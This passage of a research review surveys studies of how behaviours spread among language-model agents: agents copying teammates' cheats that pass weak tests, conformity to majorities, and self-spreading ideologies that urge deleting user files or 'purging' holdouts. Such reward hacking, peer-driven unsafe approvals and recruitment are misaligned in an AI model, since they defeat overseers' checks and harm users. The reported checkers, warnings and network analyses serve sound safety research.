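In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a Claude model copied the most on first attempts and an OpenAI model hardly copied at all. Vaid found the opposite: GPT-5.6 Luna copied accepted cheats almost every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. The two studies tested different versions of these models, so developers may have changed the behaviour between versions. The tasks also differed. Honest code could pass in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but in Vaid's it always failed, and an agent could see the failure before submitting.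 The last column of the table is therefore closer to Vaid's experiments, and it shows that GPT-5.5 cheated in a quarter of cases. Neither study supports a general ranking of companies.

The form of the cheat also mattered. The Gemma source's cheat looked out of place in a solution, and no model given ten examples of it cheated in more than about a fifth of first attempts.

### When cheating grows along a chain

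Hu and colleagues then set up a chain in which only the first agent learned from the source's code. Each later agent learned from the code of the agent before it, and only work that had passed the weak check was handed on. They also derived a condition for cheating to grow from a small start. Let *x* be the share of cheats among passing submissions, *k* the number of examples each agent sees, *θ* the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and *u* the chance that it passes honestly after seeing none.

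While *x* is small, an agent has a chance of about *kx* of seeing one cheat, and hardly ever sees two. The share of all attempts that become successful cheats is then about *kxθ*, while about *u* pass honestly. The share of cheats among passing work in the next step is therefore about *kxθ*/*u*, so each step multiplies it by

*R* = *kθ*/*u*

Cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of problems honestly, but 1.67 if they solve only 30%. *R* is lower when agents solve more problems honestly because more of the examples are then honest work.

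The experiments are consistent with this. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that a model solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew substantially in chains that started from the Gemma source. Vaid's faulty tests are the extreme case because no honest program can pass them, so *u* is zero and every accepted example is a cheat.

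Cheats also changed as they passed along the chain, without anyone designing the changes. In the Gemini chains, comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues took the Gemini agent six steps down one chain and used it as a new source for models that had failed a first attempt. Its code spread the cheat more than the original Gemma source's code did. With ten examples, GPT-5.5 cheated in 29% of cases after seeing the Gemini agent's code, compared with 4% after seeing the Gemma source's. For Qwen3 235B, the figures were 79% and 16%.

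Cheating can become more common even if no agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators, agents that assign tasks, choose among four coders. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than an otherwise matched honest one. The orchestrators saw only each coder's pass rate on the weak check, its earlier work and, in most cases, its size and cost. This resembles the selection by users in Willis and colleagues' experiments, except that an agent makes the choice. If an orchestrator sends more work to the cheating coder, that coder's teammates also see more of its code.

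When an agent combined the work of four coders into one answer, the final answer almost never contained a cheat if an honest coder had also passed. Cheats got through mainly when no honest coder had passed, so having an honest solution that passed was again the main protection.

### Permission or a method?

An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted might infer that whoever runs the system tolerates cheating. It might also learn a method it would not have found by itself.

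Agents often don't need to be shown how to cheat. In Vaid's teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when they had no example to copy but had read a sentence explaining how the system accepts work. The models that Zhong and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, also devised their own cheats.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a case where agents did not need to learn a method to break the rule. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental rule covering large purchases. Suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much, and an agent could break the rule simply by picking a cheaper supplier from a list. When enforcement was weak, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit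 lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models, at 41 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. News about others can therefore change an agent's behaviour without teaching it a method, and in this experiment news of a punishment had more influence than news of an escape. The same effect could explain why Vaid's audit line worked.

A third of Vaid's workers cheated after seeing a reviewer reject the cheat, so permission can't be the whole explanation, unless agents take a teammate's attempt as evidence of what is normal regardless of how the reviewer responded. Some of these workers might have cheated anyway, though only 4% of agents who saw honest work did so.

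The two influences are hard to separate when a teammate gives instructions. Hu and colleagues had models trained to cheat write plans in ordinary language for honest coders to carry out. Llama 3.3 70B had copied none of the Qwen source's code, but it cheated on 41% of problems when that source planned the work and could revise the plan after each failure. Llama may have learned from the plan how to cheat, or inferred from it that cheating was its job. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had copied from code 85% of the time but cheated on only about 10% of problems under the same arrangement.

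The justifying comments allow a cleaner comparison because they change the excuse but not the method. Hu and colleagues estimated that *R* was above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when its teammates' code included such comments. Together with Okamoto and colleagues' results, this suggests that agents respond strongly to signs that an act is acceptable. A ready-made method probably has the most effect when a model can use a cheat but is unlikely to think of it.

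### Warnings and who gives them

Agents' work can be reviewed without leaving rejected cheats where other agents can read them. In teams with a planner and a coder, Hu and colleagues added a separate agent that checked each submission before release. Every checker they tested reduced the number of cheats delivered, several almost to zero, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most checkers were easier to fool when they could see that the code had passed the weak check. Asking coders to review their own work also helped, though most still cheated sometimes.

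A warning from another agent takes fewer resources than a reviewer, but its effect depends on when and where it appears. In Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating when the record had no labels, but a note in the record did not help. Warnings largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* similarly reports that beliefs were harder to dislodge once established than to prevent.

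Honest agents may also be unable to act on what they see. Vaid cites a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues of autonomous research swarms, which are large groups of agents working together on research. Some agents in the study reported a cheat to the rest but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Vaid proposes giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance.

All this depends on some agents being willing to report. Vaid's networks had 64 planted honest agents, but in a deployed team the number would depend on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured how often agents mentioned a teammate's cheating in their final reports. Two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of reports, and the other models did so in at most 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference to reporting (31% against 29%). In a real incident, OpenAI agents attacking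 the company Hugging Face cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the attack.

Willingness to report also varies with the situation. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), five leading models working with a single teammate reported deleted log entries in all 180 runs. But Claude Opus 5.5, which had reported every faulty test in Vaid's experiment, approved unsafe requests on a software task in 22% of runs when one teammate backed them and in 43% when four did. GPT-6 Astra approved none, however many teammates backed them.

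## Conformity and conventions among language models

Claude Opus 5.5 approved unsafe requests more often when more teammates backed them, which may be a sign of conformity. But conformity could also help safe dispositions survive when they put agents at a disadvantage, because a conforming agent may keep doing what most others do even when something else would benefit it more.

### The conformist model with a cost

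The standard model of conformity comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on cultural evolution. Each learner looks at three random members of the population, who each have one of two traits. If all three have the same trait, the learner adopts it. If they are split two to one, a learner who copied one of them at random would adopt the majority trait with probability 2/3. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* gives the probability for a conformist as 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. At *D* = 1, the learner always follows the majority of the three.

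Let *p* be the share of the population with the safe trait. A learner sees three safe examples with probability *p*³, two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and one with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Multiplying each of these by the chance of then adopting the safe trait, and adding the results, gives

new share = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

which is the formula quoted in *Conformity in mate choice*. The safe trait gains if more than half the population has it and loses if fewer do. With *D* = 0.3, a trait at 60% rises to 61.4% in one step. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes that even weak conformity eventually carries the initially more common trait to the whole population.

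Now suppose that the safe trait has a cost and that agents also tend to copy those who earn more. This second kind of copying lowers the safe share by *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) per step, where *s* measures how much more often safe agents switch than unsafe ones when the two types meet. For instance, if each agent compares itself with one random other under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a payoff gap of 0.2 makes *s* about 0.1. Safe agents then switch in 55% of such comparisons and unsafe agents in 45%. When both effects are small they simply add up:

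change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*D*(2*p* − 1) − *s*]

The bracket is zero when 2*p* − 1 = *s*/*D*, so the safe trait grows only above the threshold

*p*\* = 1/2 + *s*/(2*D*)

With *D* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, the threshold is 1/2 + 0.1/0.6, or two thirds. A safe trait that starts at 80% gains about 1.3 percentage points in the next step and eventually takes over despite its disadvantage. One that starts at 60% loses about 1 point and eventually disappears. If *s* is as large as *D*, the threshold reaches 100% and no majority is large enough to keep the trait from declining.

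This formula does not depend on who benefits. Conformity can therefore preserve acts that help only outsiders, such as reporting a faulty test, which no interaction graph could protect in the donation game. But it also protects an unsafe shortcut, which needs a share of only one third to take over because it has a higher payoff.

The protection also fails if agents don't wait for a majority. In Vaid's coding teams, one accepted cheat was usually enough to make an agent cheat, so honest agents gained little from outnumbering the cheaters.

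### How strongly language models follow a majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured conformity in nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political. In a typical run, 50 agents using the same model each held one of two opinions. At each step the software picked an agent, showed it a list of the opinions all the others supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own earlier opinion.

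One curve fitted almost every combination of model and opinions. Let *m* be the first opinion's lead, meaning its share minus the other's. The agent chooses the first opinion with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*g*(*m* + *h*)))

This has the same form as the Fermi rule, with the majority's lead in place of the payoff gap. The majority force *g* sets how sharply an agent responds to the lead, and *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. If *g* is above 1, an agent exaggerates small leads, which is conformity in Boyd and Richerson's sense.

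A bias shifts the tipping point away from one half, much as a cost does. With *g* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the first opinion wins in a large population if it starts with more than about 29% support. If it starts with less, the population settles at about 94% support for the other opinion, even though every agent is biased towards the first. A strong enough bias removes this second outcome, and for *g* = 2 the limit is *h* = 0.27 by De Marzo and colleagues' formula.

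Gemma 3 27B showed both patterns. From an even split, its populations always moved towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". But when only 10% of agents started with "gender self-identification", nearly every population settled on the other opinion. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma's populations ended up supporting renewable energy from every starting point. Populations could become stuck on the opinion that the model did not favour in over 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

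Agents that are present only temporarily can have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to 50 ordinary Gemma agents debating gender and sex. The population switched and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. In the most vulnerable cases, stubborn agents numbering under 10% of the population were enough to cause a lasting switch, but on a question about energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. The ordinary agents had no memory, so the new opinion persisted only because each agent kept seeing it in the others.

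De Marzo and colleagues call such a population misaligned, by which they mean only that it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. Their pairs of options include cats and dogs. The agents' only information was the list of opinions, so they may have followed the majority more closely than they would if they could check a claim or had a rule to obey. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, mentions follow-up research suggesting that models can also conform to incorrect answers.

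In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo and two colleagues reported that language models' tendency to follow the majority weakens as groups grow, and that a given model stops reaching agreement beyond a critical group size. According to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, when agents chose between two arbitrary options, that size was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group tested. These models are now old, but the more capable ones generally agreed in larger groups. Conformity may therefore become stronger as models improve, whether the majority's behaviour is safe or unsafe.

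### Conventions and group size

A convention is a choice that benefits those who make it because others make it too, such as which side of the road to drive on. Unlike cooperating in the donation game, following a convention involves no sacrifice for anyone else's benefit. Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which two agents each choose a word without seeing the other's choice and score points if the words match.

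Flint and colleagues used a version with two words, a reward of 100 points for a match and a penalty of 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered its last five games, and the software drew pairs at random from the whole population. To simulate large groups, they measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then had simulated agents choose with those probabilities. They used 11 word pairs with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

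Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, yet groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. Luck in the first few games can decide the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, leaving any slight asymmetry in how the model responds to its memories to decide the outcome.

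The group's choice can be the opposite of the individual's. A single Llama 3.1 70B agent with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues stress that these are biases in the coordination task, not departures from human values.

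### Which networks reach a single convention

In Flint and colleagues' experiment, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents in networks of 1,000 to 100,000. They compared a well-mixed population with a random network where every agent had exactly four neighbours, a scale-free network with large hubs, and a more even network where most agents had four or five links.

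For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, these populations reached a single convention in every run on every network. Agreement was usually slower on sparse networks, taking up to 12 times as long for the model QwQ-32B with four neighbours per agent. When Passaro and colleagues gave each agent 16 neighbours instead, no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long as in the well-mixed population. Llama populations, however, agreed fastest on the sparse networks for some word pairs.

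The network sometimes changed the result as well as the speed. GPT-4o populations chose "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of well-mixed runs, but chose "short" in at least 94.5% of runs with four neighbours. Large well-mixed Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old", whereas those with four fixed neighbours always did. That agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly, and disappeared when the software reshuffled the links before every game.

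Lasting local conventions appeared in a smaller experiment. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among ten letters. Each had three neighbours. In four of the eight networks, links crossed the whole group, so any two agents were only a few steps apart. The other four had tighter clusters or longer paths between agents.

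The clustered networks ended with more letters in use than the others, whether agents remembered two, five or ten games. Neighbours usually matched each other, so agents could do well locally while the group remained divided. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network. It also helped the clustered networks settle sooner, in 190 rounds with a memory of ten games and 926 with a memory of two. In the other networks, longer memory delayed settling from 419 rounds to 615.

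A rule in which agents expect partners to repeat their recent behaviour fitted the agents' choices better than one in which agents repeat whatever has scored well. This adds to the evidence that language models respond more to what others do than to how well that behaviour scores.

The two studies are compatible, because Passaro and colleagues' sparse networks were random and had few clusters. Their agents also chose between two words instead of ten and played up to 100,000 rounds, each with as many games as there were agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert stopped after the equivalent of 100 such rounds, so some of their local conventions might have died out in a longer run.

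### How many committed agents it takes

A committed minority, a group that uses an alternative whatever its partners do, can overturn an established convention. In networks of 10,000 agents, Passaro and colleagues measured the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that overturned a convention in at least half the runs.

The critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents sat in the network. On the network with large hubs, the median was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they sat at random positions and 35% when they had the fewest links. On the more even network, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%.

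The first three figures each correspond to about 16% of the places in the games. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have that share because they average 55 links each, compared with fewer than nine across the whole population. The least-connected 35% mostly have four links each, which gives them about the same share, as a random 16% of agents would have. Success therefore seems to depend on the committed agents' share of the interactions rather than their number. De Marzo and colleagues make a similar point about online platforms, where a small group can look like a majority by posting more than everyone else.

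The next table compares networks in which the committed agents have random positions. The preferred convention is the one the model usually reaches in a well-mixed population.

| Model | To overturn the preferred convention: well-mixed | Four neighbours each | To overturn the other convention: well-mixed | Four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
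| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Conventions among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents were easiest to overturn on the sparse network and hardest to overturn in the well-mixed population. Llama's preferred conventions were harder to overturn on the sparse network, while almost any opposition overturned its other conventions. A test in a well-mixed population could therefore overstate how secure a convention is for some models.

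### Why the number of neighbours matters

The threshold formula assumes that all agents conform equally strongly. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that an agent's response also depends on how many neighbours it has. Their agents, running on the small model Mistral 7B, played social media users who wanted engagement. Each agent was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too.

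When 2 of an agent's 10 neighbours had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction is the same, so the agents did not follow a fixed fraction of their neighbours. They did not follow a fixed number either. Content mattered most for agents with few neighbours. When one of three neighbours had shared a post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts.

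Baumann and Starnini then simulated the spread of the posts on networks of 1,000 agents, starting with a random group of sharers. On a scale-free network, a post reached at least half the agents once the initial group exceeded 6% to 15% of the population. On a random network with an average of five links per agent, the threshold was 6% to 21%. On a very sparse network, with an average of two links per agent, only the gun post spread suddenly, from 1.6% of agents at the start to 73% at the end.

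Hubs made these populations easier to tip even though the first sharers were placed at random, an effect that did not generally hold for conventions. One likely reason is that agents here cannot undo sharing, while an agent that declines gets another chance to share each time another neighbour does. A hub has many neighbours, so it gets many chances to share and then exposes many other agents.

Baumann and Starnini used single-agent responses to calculate how posts would spread, and the results closely matched the cascades among full language-model agents as long as they used responses measured for each number of neighbours. But when they averaged over those numbers, the calculation for the scale-free network predicted that a post would take off from almost no initial sharers. To predict how a safe or unsafe habit will spread, a developer would therefore need to test agents with the number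 of neighbours they will have in use.

### Do people behave the same way?

Damon Centola ran the best-known experiments with people. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), he built artificial online health communities and tracked how a health behaviour spread through them. The study recruited over 1,500 people, according to the Network Dynamics Group's *Spreading Behavior Online*. The behaviour spread farther and faster on clustered lattices than on random networks, because people were much more likely to adopt it after several neighbours reinforced it.

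Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, describe a trade-off between random networks, which provide reach, and clustered networks, which provide reinforcement. The same trade-off seems to apply to language models. Beliefs spread further on clustered networks, as the health behaviour did, whereas cheating on coding tests, if anything, spread further on random ones. The gun post in Baumann and Starnini's study resembles the cheating, since one neighbour sharing it was often enough for an agent to share it too.

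The comparison with people is less close for conventions. Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had people play the naming game on three networks. Penn Today (2015) reports that groups in which people kept the same four partners never agreed on one name. Groups in which people met a new random partner each round did agree, even with 96 players. The simulated language-model agents nearly always agreed, even with four fixed partners. They had only two words to choose from and far more time than people would tolerate, so the difference may come from how the experiments were set up. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's clustered agents stayed divided, as the people did, when they had ten letters to choose from and fewer rounds.

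Passaro and colleagues cite a later experiment by Centola and colleagues in which the critical mass among people was 25%. Earlier estimates for well-mixed populations of language models range from 2% to 67%, so the human figure is a poor guide to any particular model.

### Do separate clusters preserve safe norms or unsafe ones?

Clusters can preserve either, because agents inside them mostly see one another. But if the safe norm has a cost, clusters protect it less well. Suppose each agent in a cluster takes a fixed share of its examples from outside, where everyone has the opposite trait. With *D* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, Boyd and Richerson's model with the added cost gives these limits on outside contact:

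- A safe cluster in an unsafe population survives if outsiders supply less than about 1.6% of the examples.
- An unsafe cluster in a safe population survives up to about 6%.

Without the cost, the two limits would be equal. Stronger conformity raises both. The same figures apply to committed minorities in a well-mixed population. About 1.6% of agents committed to the unsafe trait would tip a safe population to that trait, but reversing the change would take about 6% committed to the safe trait.

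No experiment described here has tested this asymmetry with language models, since the words and letters in the naming games were equally rewarding. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results suggest how clusters could become more isolated over time. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents because they met conflicting conventions. An operator who removed the lowest-scoring agents would tend to remove these linking agents, and the clusters would lose the outside examples that might displace an unsafe norm.

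Separating agents into clusters therefore makes most sense when nearly all of them already behave safely and the danger comes from outside. If one cluster has adopted an unsafe norm, more contact with a safe majority is the better remedy, provided the majority is well above the threshold. Agents committed to the safe norm could also help, and Passaro and colleagues' results suggest placing them at the hubs. An attacker could use the hubs in the same way, and would need fewer agents because the unsafe norm brings higher rewards.

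## Self-propagating ideas in teams and chains of agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term "mind virus" for an idea that includes the aim of passing it on to other agents. The committed agents in the naming game, by contrast, never tried to recruit anyone. Holding a mind virus gives an agent no payoff, so the idea spreads by exposure and persuasion instead of payoff-biased imitation.

### A team of six coding agents

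In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' two settings, six agents shared a software project. Five of them took tasks from a common queue, worked on the same files and could message one another. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt contained an ideology and an instruction to win the others over to it. Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The harmful ones were the dominance of one country (China, Germany or the United States) and the supremacy of AI over people.

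Near the end, the software warned the agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them one last turn to write in their memory files. Another model then read the files. An agent counted as a convert only if its notes clearly advocated the ideology.

When the sixth agent could message all the others, the ideas often spread. When it could message only one agent, which could message the other four, far fewer agents adopted the ideas, mostly because they didn't spread from that one agent to the other four.

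Some of this drop follows from the network alone. Suppose an agent that hears the idea has a 60% chance of adopting it. If the sixth agent reaches everyone, it converts three of the five on average, even if the converts recruit nobody. With a go-between, the average is 0.6 + 0.6 × 4 × 0.6, or about two. The go-between was probably also a weaker recruiter, since it had coding tasks to do and no system prompt telling it to spread the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues had also selected the ideas for how well they spread when everyone was within reach, which may exaggerate the difference.

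*Contagion Networks* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the preferences of agents that evaluate one another. Among three copies of one DeepSeek model, preferences faded along a chain but grew when all three were connected. The connected group's growth factor was 1.40, where anything above 1 means amplification. But random evaluations gave 1.19, so the procedure itself accounts for part of the growth.

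### A chain of brief meetings

The other setting is a simple model of large, loosely connected networks such as Moltbook, a social network of deployed agents. Each agent has its own computer with a memory file and a file of standing instructions, which the software inserts into its system prompt and the agent can edit. An agent carrying the idea meets a newcomer, and they exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wipes their context, leaving only their files. If the newcomer's files contain the idea and would lead it to pass the idea on, it becomes a carrier and meets another newcomer. Each such step is called a hop.

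A successful idea would soon have too many carriers to simulate. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the current carriers. The share of meetings that produced a new carrier gives the chance of transmission at that hop.

Many of the tests used ideas that led agents to perform an action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. After a small drop at the second hop, the chance of transmission stayed roughly constant. It depended strongly on where the carrier had stored the idea:

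| Carrier | Newcomer became a carrier | Carrier failed to pass the idea on | Newcomer did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent in the chain | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later carrier, idea in standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later carrier, idea only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An idea in the standing instructions is in the agent's system prompt from the moment it starts. When the idea was only in another file, the agent often overlooked or dismissed it and never mentioned it to the next agent. Storing a disposition in the system prompt therefore helps it spread as well as last longer. Later carriers passed the idea on in about half of their meetings overall, because 88% of them had it in their standing instructions.

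### Which agents take up an idea

Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. In the coding team, the benign ideologies spread among both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, while the harmful ones spread mainly among Gemini agents. Even among Gemini agents, those that had adopted AI supremacy went as far as running a network command in only one of 20 trials. But agents that had adopted harmful ideologies often discussed how to convert or "purge" those that had not.

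More capable models were mostly less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. An agent that started with the idea in its own instructions deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant in the chain, though less so when its standing instructions were empty. GPT-5.4 was an exception. It resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain it took up the actions about as readily as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

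The spread of ideas also depended on the agents' situation. Agents with no defined role and nothing to do were the most susceptible. Coding tasks reduced transmission, mainly because carriers focused on the work and didn't mention the idea. Agents were also more suspicious when their prompt described the meeting as part of a social network. On a mock social network, where ideas had to spread through posts, no idea got past the first agent it persuaded, whose own posts mixed it with the site's other topics.

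The strongest protection was a short paragraph in the standing instructions that described self-spreading ideas and asked the agent to help stop them. It cut transmission of the actions to practically zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried more than 150 versions of the ideas designed to get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop.

The warning probably works so well because the successful ideas all contained explicit instructions to pass them on, which makes them easy to recognise. It might be much less effective against the cheating in Vaid's coding teams, which spread without such instructions.

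### Drift

An idea can keep spreading while its content changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed the ideologies over up to ten hops and measured spread and content separately. They counted an agent as a carrier if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if that no longer resembled the original. They then asked the agent questions that would reveal the original ideology, such as a request for advice on shutting down a fleet of AI agents.

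Some ideologies survived mostly intact, while others lost their original content but spread just as well as before. In one chain, a call for AI rights became a custom of treating each new agent as real, and the demand for rights disappeared. In another, a claim about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer and operating system the agents ran on.

The idea changed for two main reasons. Agents often avoided overwriting their default instructions to be helpful and merged the idea with them instead. They also retold the idea in their own words, usually in a shorter form that other agents would accept more easily. Ideas that agents copied word for word changed much less.

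In a test over 20 hops, all four action ideas survived, and altered versions of two of them spread better than the originals. This meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. However, the test was artificial because the experimenters deleted every file between hops except the standing instructions.

Language models also change ordinary text as they pass it on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and found that properties of the text shifted, sometimes in opposite directions for different models. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through 50 agents stayed unchanged for long stretches between bursts of rewriting. The word "magic" remained almost throughout, while "learn" disappeared after a few steps.

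A disposition can therefore be lost while a slogan associated with it continues to spread. Agents that repeat "we always report broken tests" may not report one. A disposition can also spread without being mentioned. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave the first of six agents in a chain a hidden preference for an animal. Later agents named that animal more often than usual, although the messages between them never mentioned it. The effect weakened with each hop but was still present at the end of the chain. Reading the messages would not have revealed this preference, so developers need to test what agents do to find out which dispositions have spread.

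### How many meetings an idea needs

Let *p* be the chance that a carrier passes an idea on when it meets a newcomer. A carrier that meets *n* newcomers produces *np* new carriers on average. The number of carriers grows from one round to the next if *np* is above 1, which means that

*n* > 1/*p*

In a diagram of the chain, one of six meetings succeeds, a rate Papadopoulos and colleagues give as about 16%. With *p* = 0.16, 1/*p* is 6.25, so six meetings per carrier are slightly too few to keep the idea spreading, and seven are enough.

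| Newcomers each carrier meets | New carriers per carrier | Average number of carriers after ten rounds, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 110 |

These are averages, and chance matters a great deal at the start. With seven meetings per carrier, an idea that starts with a single agent still dies out about three-quarters of the time.

The action ideas in the chain had a *p* of about 0.5, so three meetings per carrier would be enough for the number of carriers to grow. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected these ideas for their ability to spread, and most of the tests used two fairly susceptible models. If three quarters of the agents in a network were immune, *p* would fall to 0.125, and each carrier would need more than eight meetings.

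Because ideas drift as they are passed on, a disposition must meet a stricter condition to keep spreading. Suppose each carrier meets three newcomers and *p* is 0.5, but only 60% of the new carriers receive the idea intact. The number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, so the slogan spreads. But the number that hold the original idea changes by a factor of 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 per round, so the disposition dies out.

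The condition assumes that carriers keep meeting agents that have not yet heard the idea. If an agent always deals with the same *k* neighbours, one of them is the agent it caught the idea from, which leaves at most *k* − 1 to convert. With *p* = 0.16, each agent then needs eight neighbours instead of seven, and more if its neighbours are also linked to one another. The condition also assumes that one carrier is often enough to convert an agent, which was not true for most of the posts in Baumann and Starnini's study.

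### Why hubs lower the threshold

An idea spreads more easily when the number of meetings varies widely between agents. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed this in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* with a standard model of disease. Carriers infect each neighbour at one rate and recover at another, and they can be reinfected after recovering. The effective spreading rate, *λ*, is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate.

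Their equations imply that an infection persists if *λ* exceeds

(average degree) / (average of the squared degrees)

In a network of 1,000 agents with six contacts each, the threshold is 6/36, or about 0.17. If 990 of the agents have five contacts each and the other ten have 105 each, the average is still six, but the average of the squared number of contacts rises from 36 to 135, so the threshold falls to 6/135, or about 0.044. An idea with *λ* = 0.1 would die out in the even network and persist in the one with hubs.

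This is because so many links lead to hubs. Hubs make up 1% of the agents in the example, but a randomly chosen link leads to one 17.5% of the time. An agent reached by following a link therefore has 22.5 contacts on average, and the threshold is 1/22.5.

This also makes hubs the best place for a defence. If the ten hubs (1% of the agents) were warned and never became carriers, and the links were otherwise random, then by the same formula the threshold for the remaining agents would be about 0.23, making this network more resistant than the even one.

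In an infinitely large scale-free network, the average of the squared degrees has no limit and the threshold is zero, so any infection can persist, however slowly it spreads. Real networks are finite, and *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that this keeps the threshold above zero. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the effect also disappears when the exponent of the degree distribution is above 4, because large hubs are then too rare.

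An idea can also persist without spreading to most agents. For a scale-free network with an average of six links, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximation predicts that about 7% of agents will carry the idea in the long run at *λ* = 0.1, and 0.25% at *λ* = 0.05. They proposed that this explains why computer viruses in the late 1990s survived for months at very low levels, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Ideas among agents could be similarly hard to eradicate. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once many agents carry an idea, an operator would have to reset most of them at once, or the remaining carriers would spread it again.

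The model assumes that a hub with 105 contacts can influence each of them as strongly as an agent with five contacts can. That is plausible for an agent whose posts everyone reads, but less so for one that has to hold 105 conversations. In the simulations reported in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), outbreaks generally became more likely as agents had more contacts, provided each link carried the same exposure. When each sender instead divided a fixed amount of exposure among its contacts, the average growth factor did not depend on the number of contacts.

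### Could a safe disposition spread this way?

The whale case shows that an idea can spread among agents even when it benefits only outsiders. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause, started writing software to interpret whale calls, and recorded the project in their memory files. The donation game could not have produced this, but nobody was scoring these agents or replacing the ones that neglected their work. Although the project's content was harmless, it took agents away from the job their user had given them.

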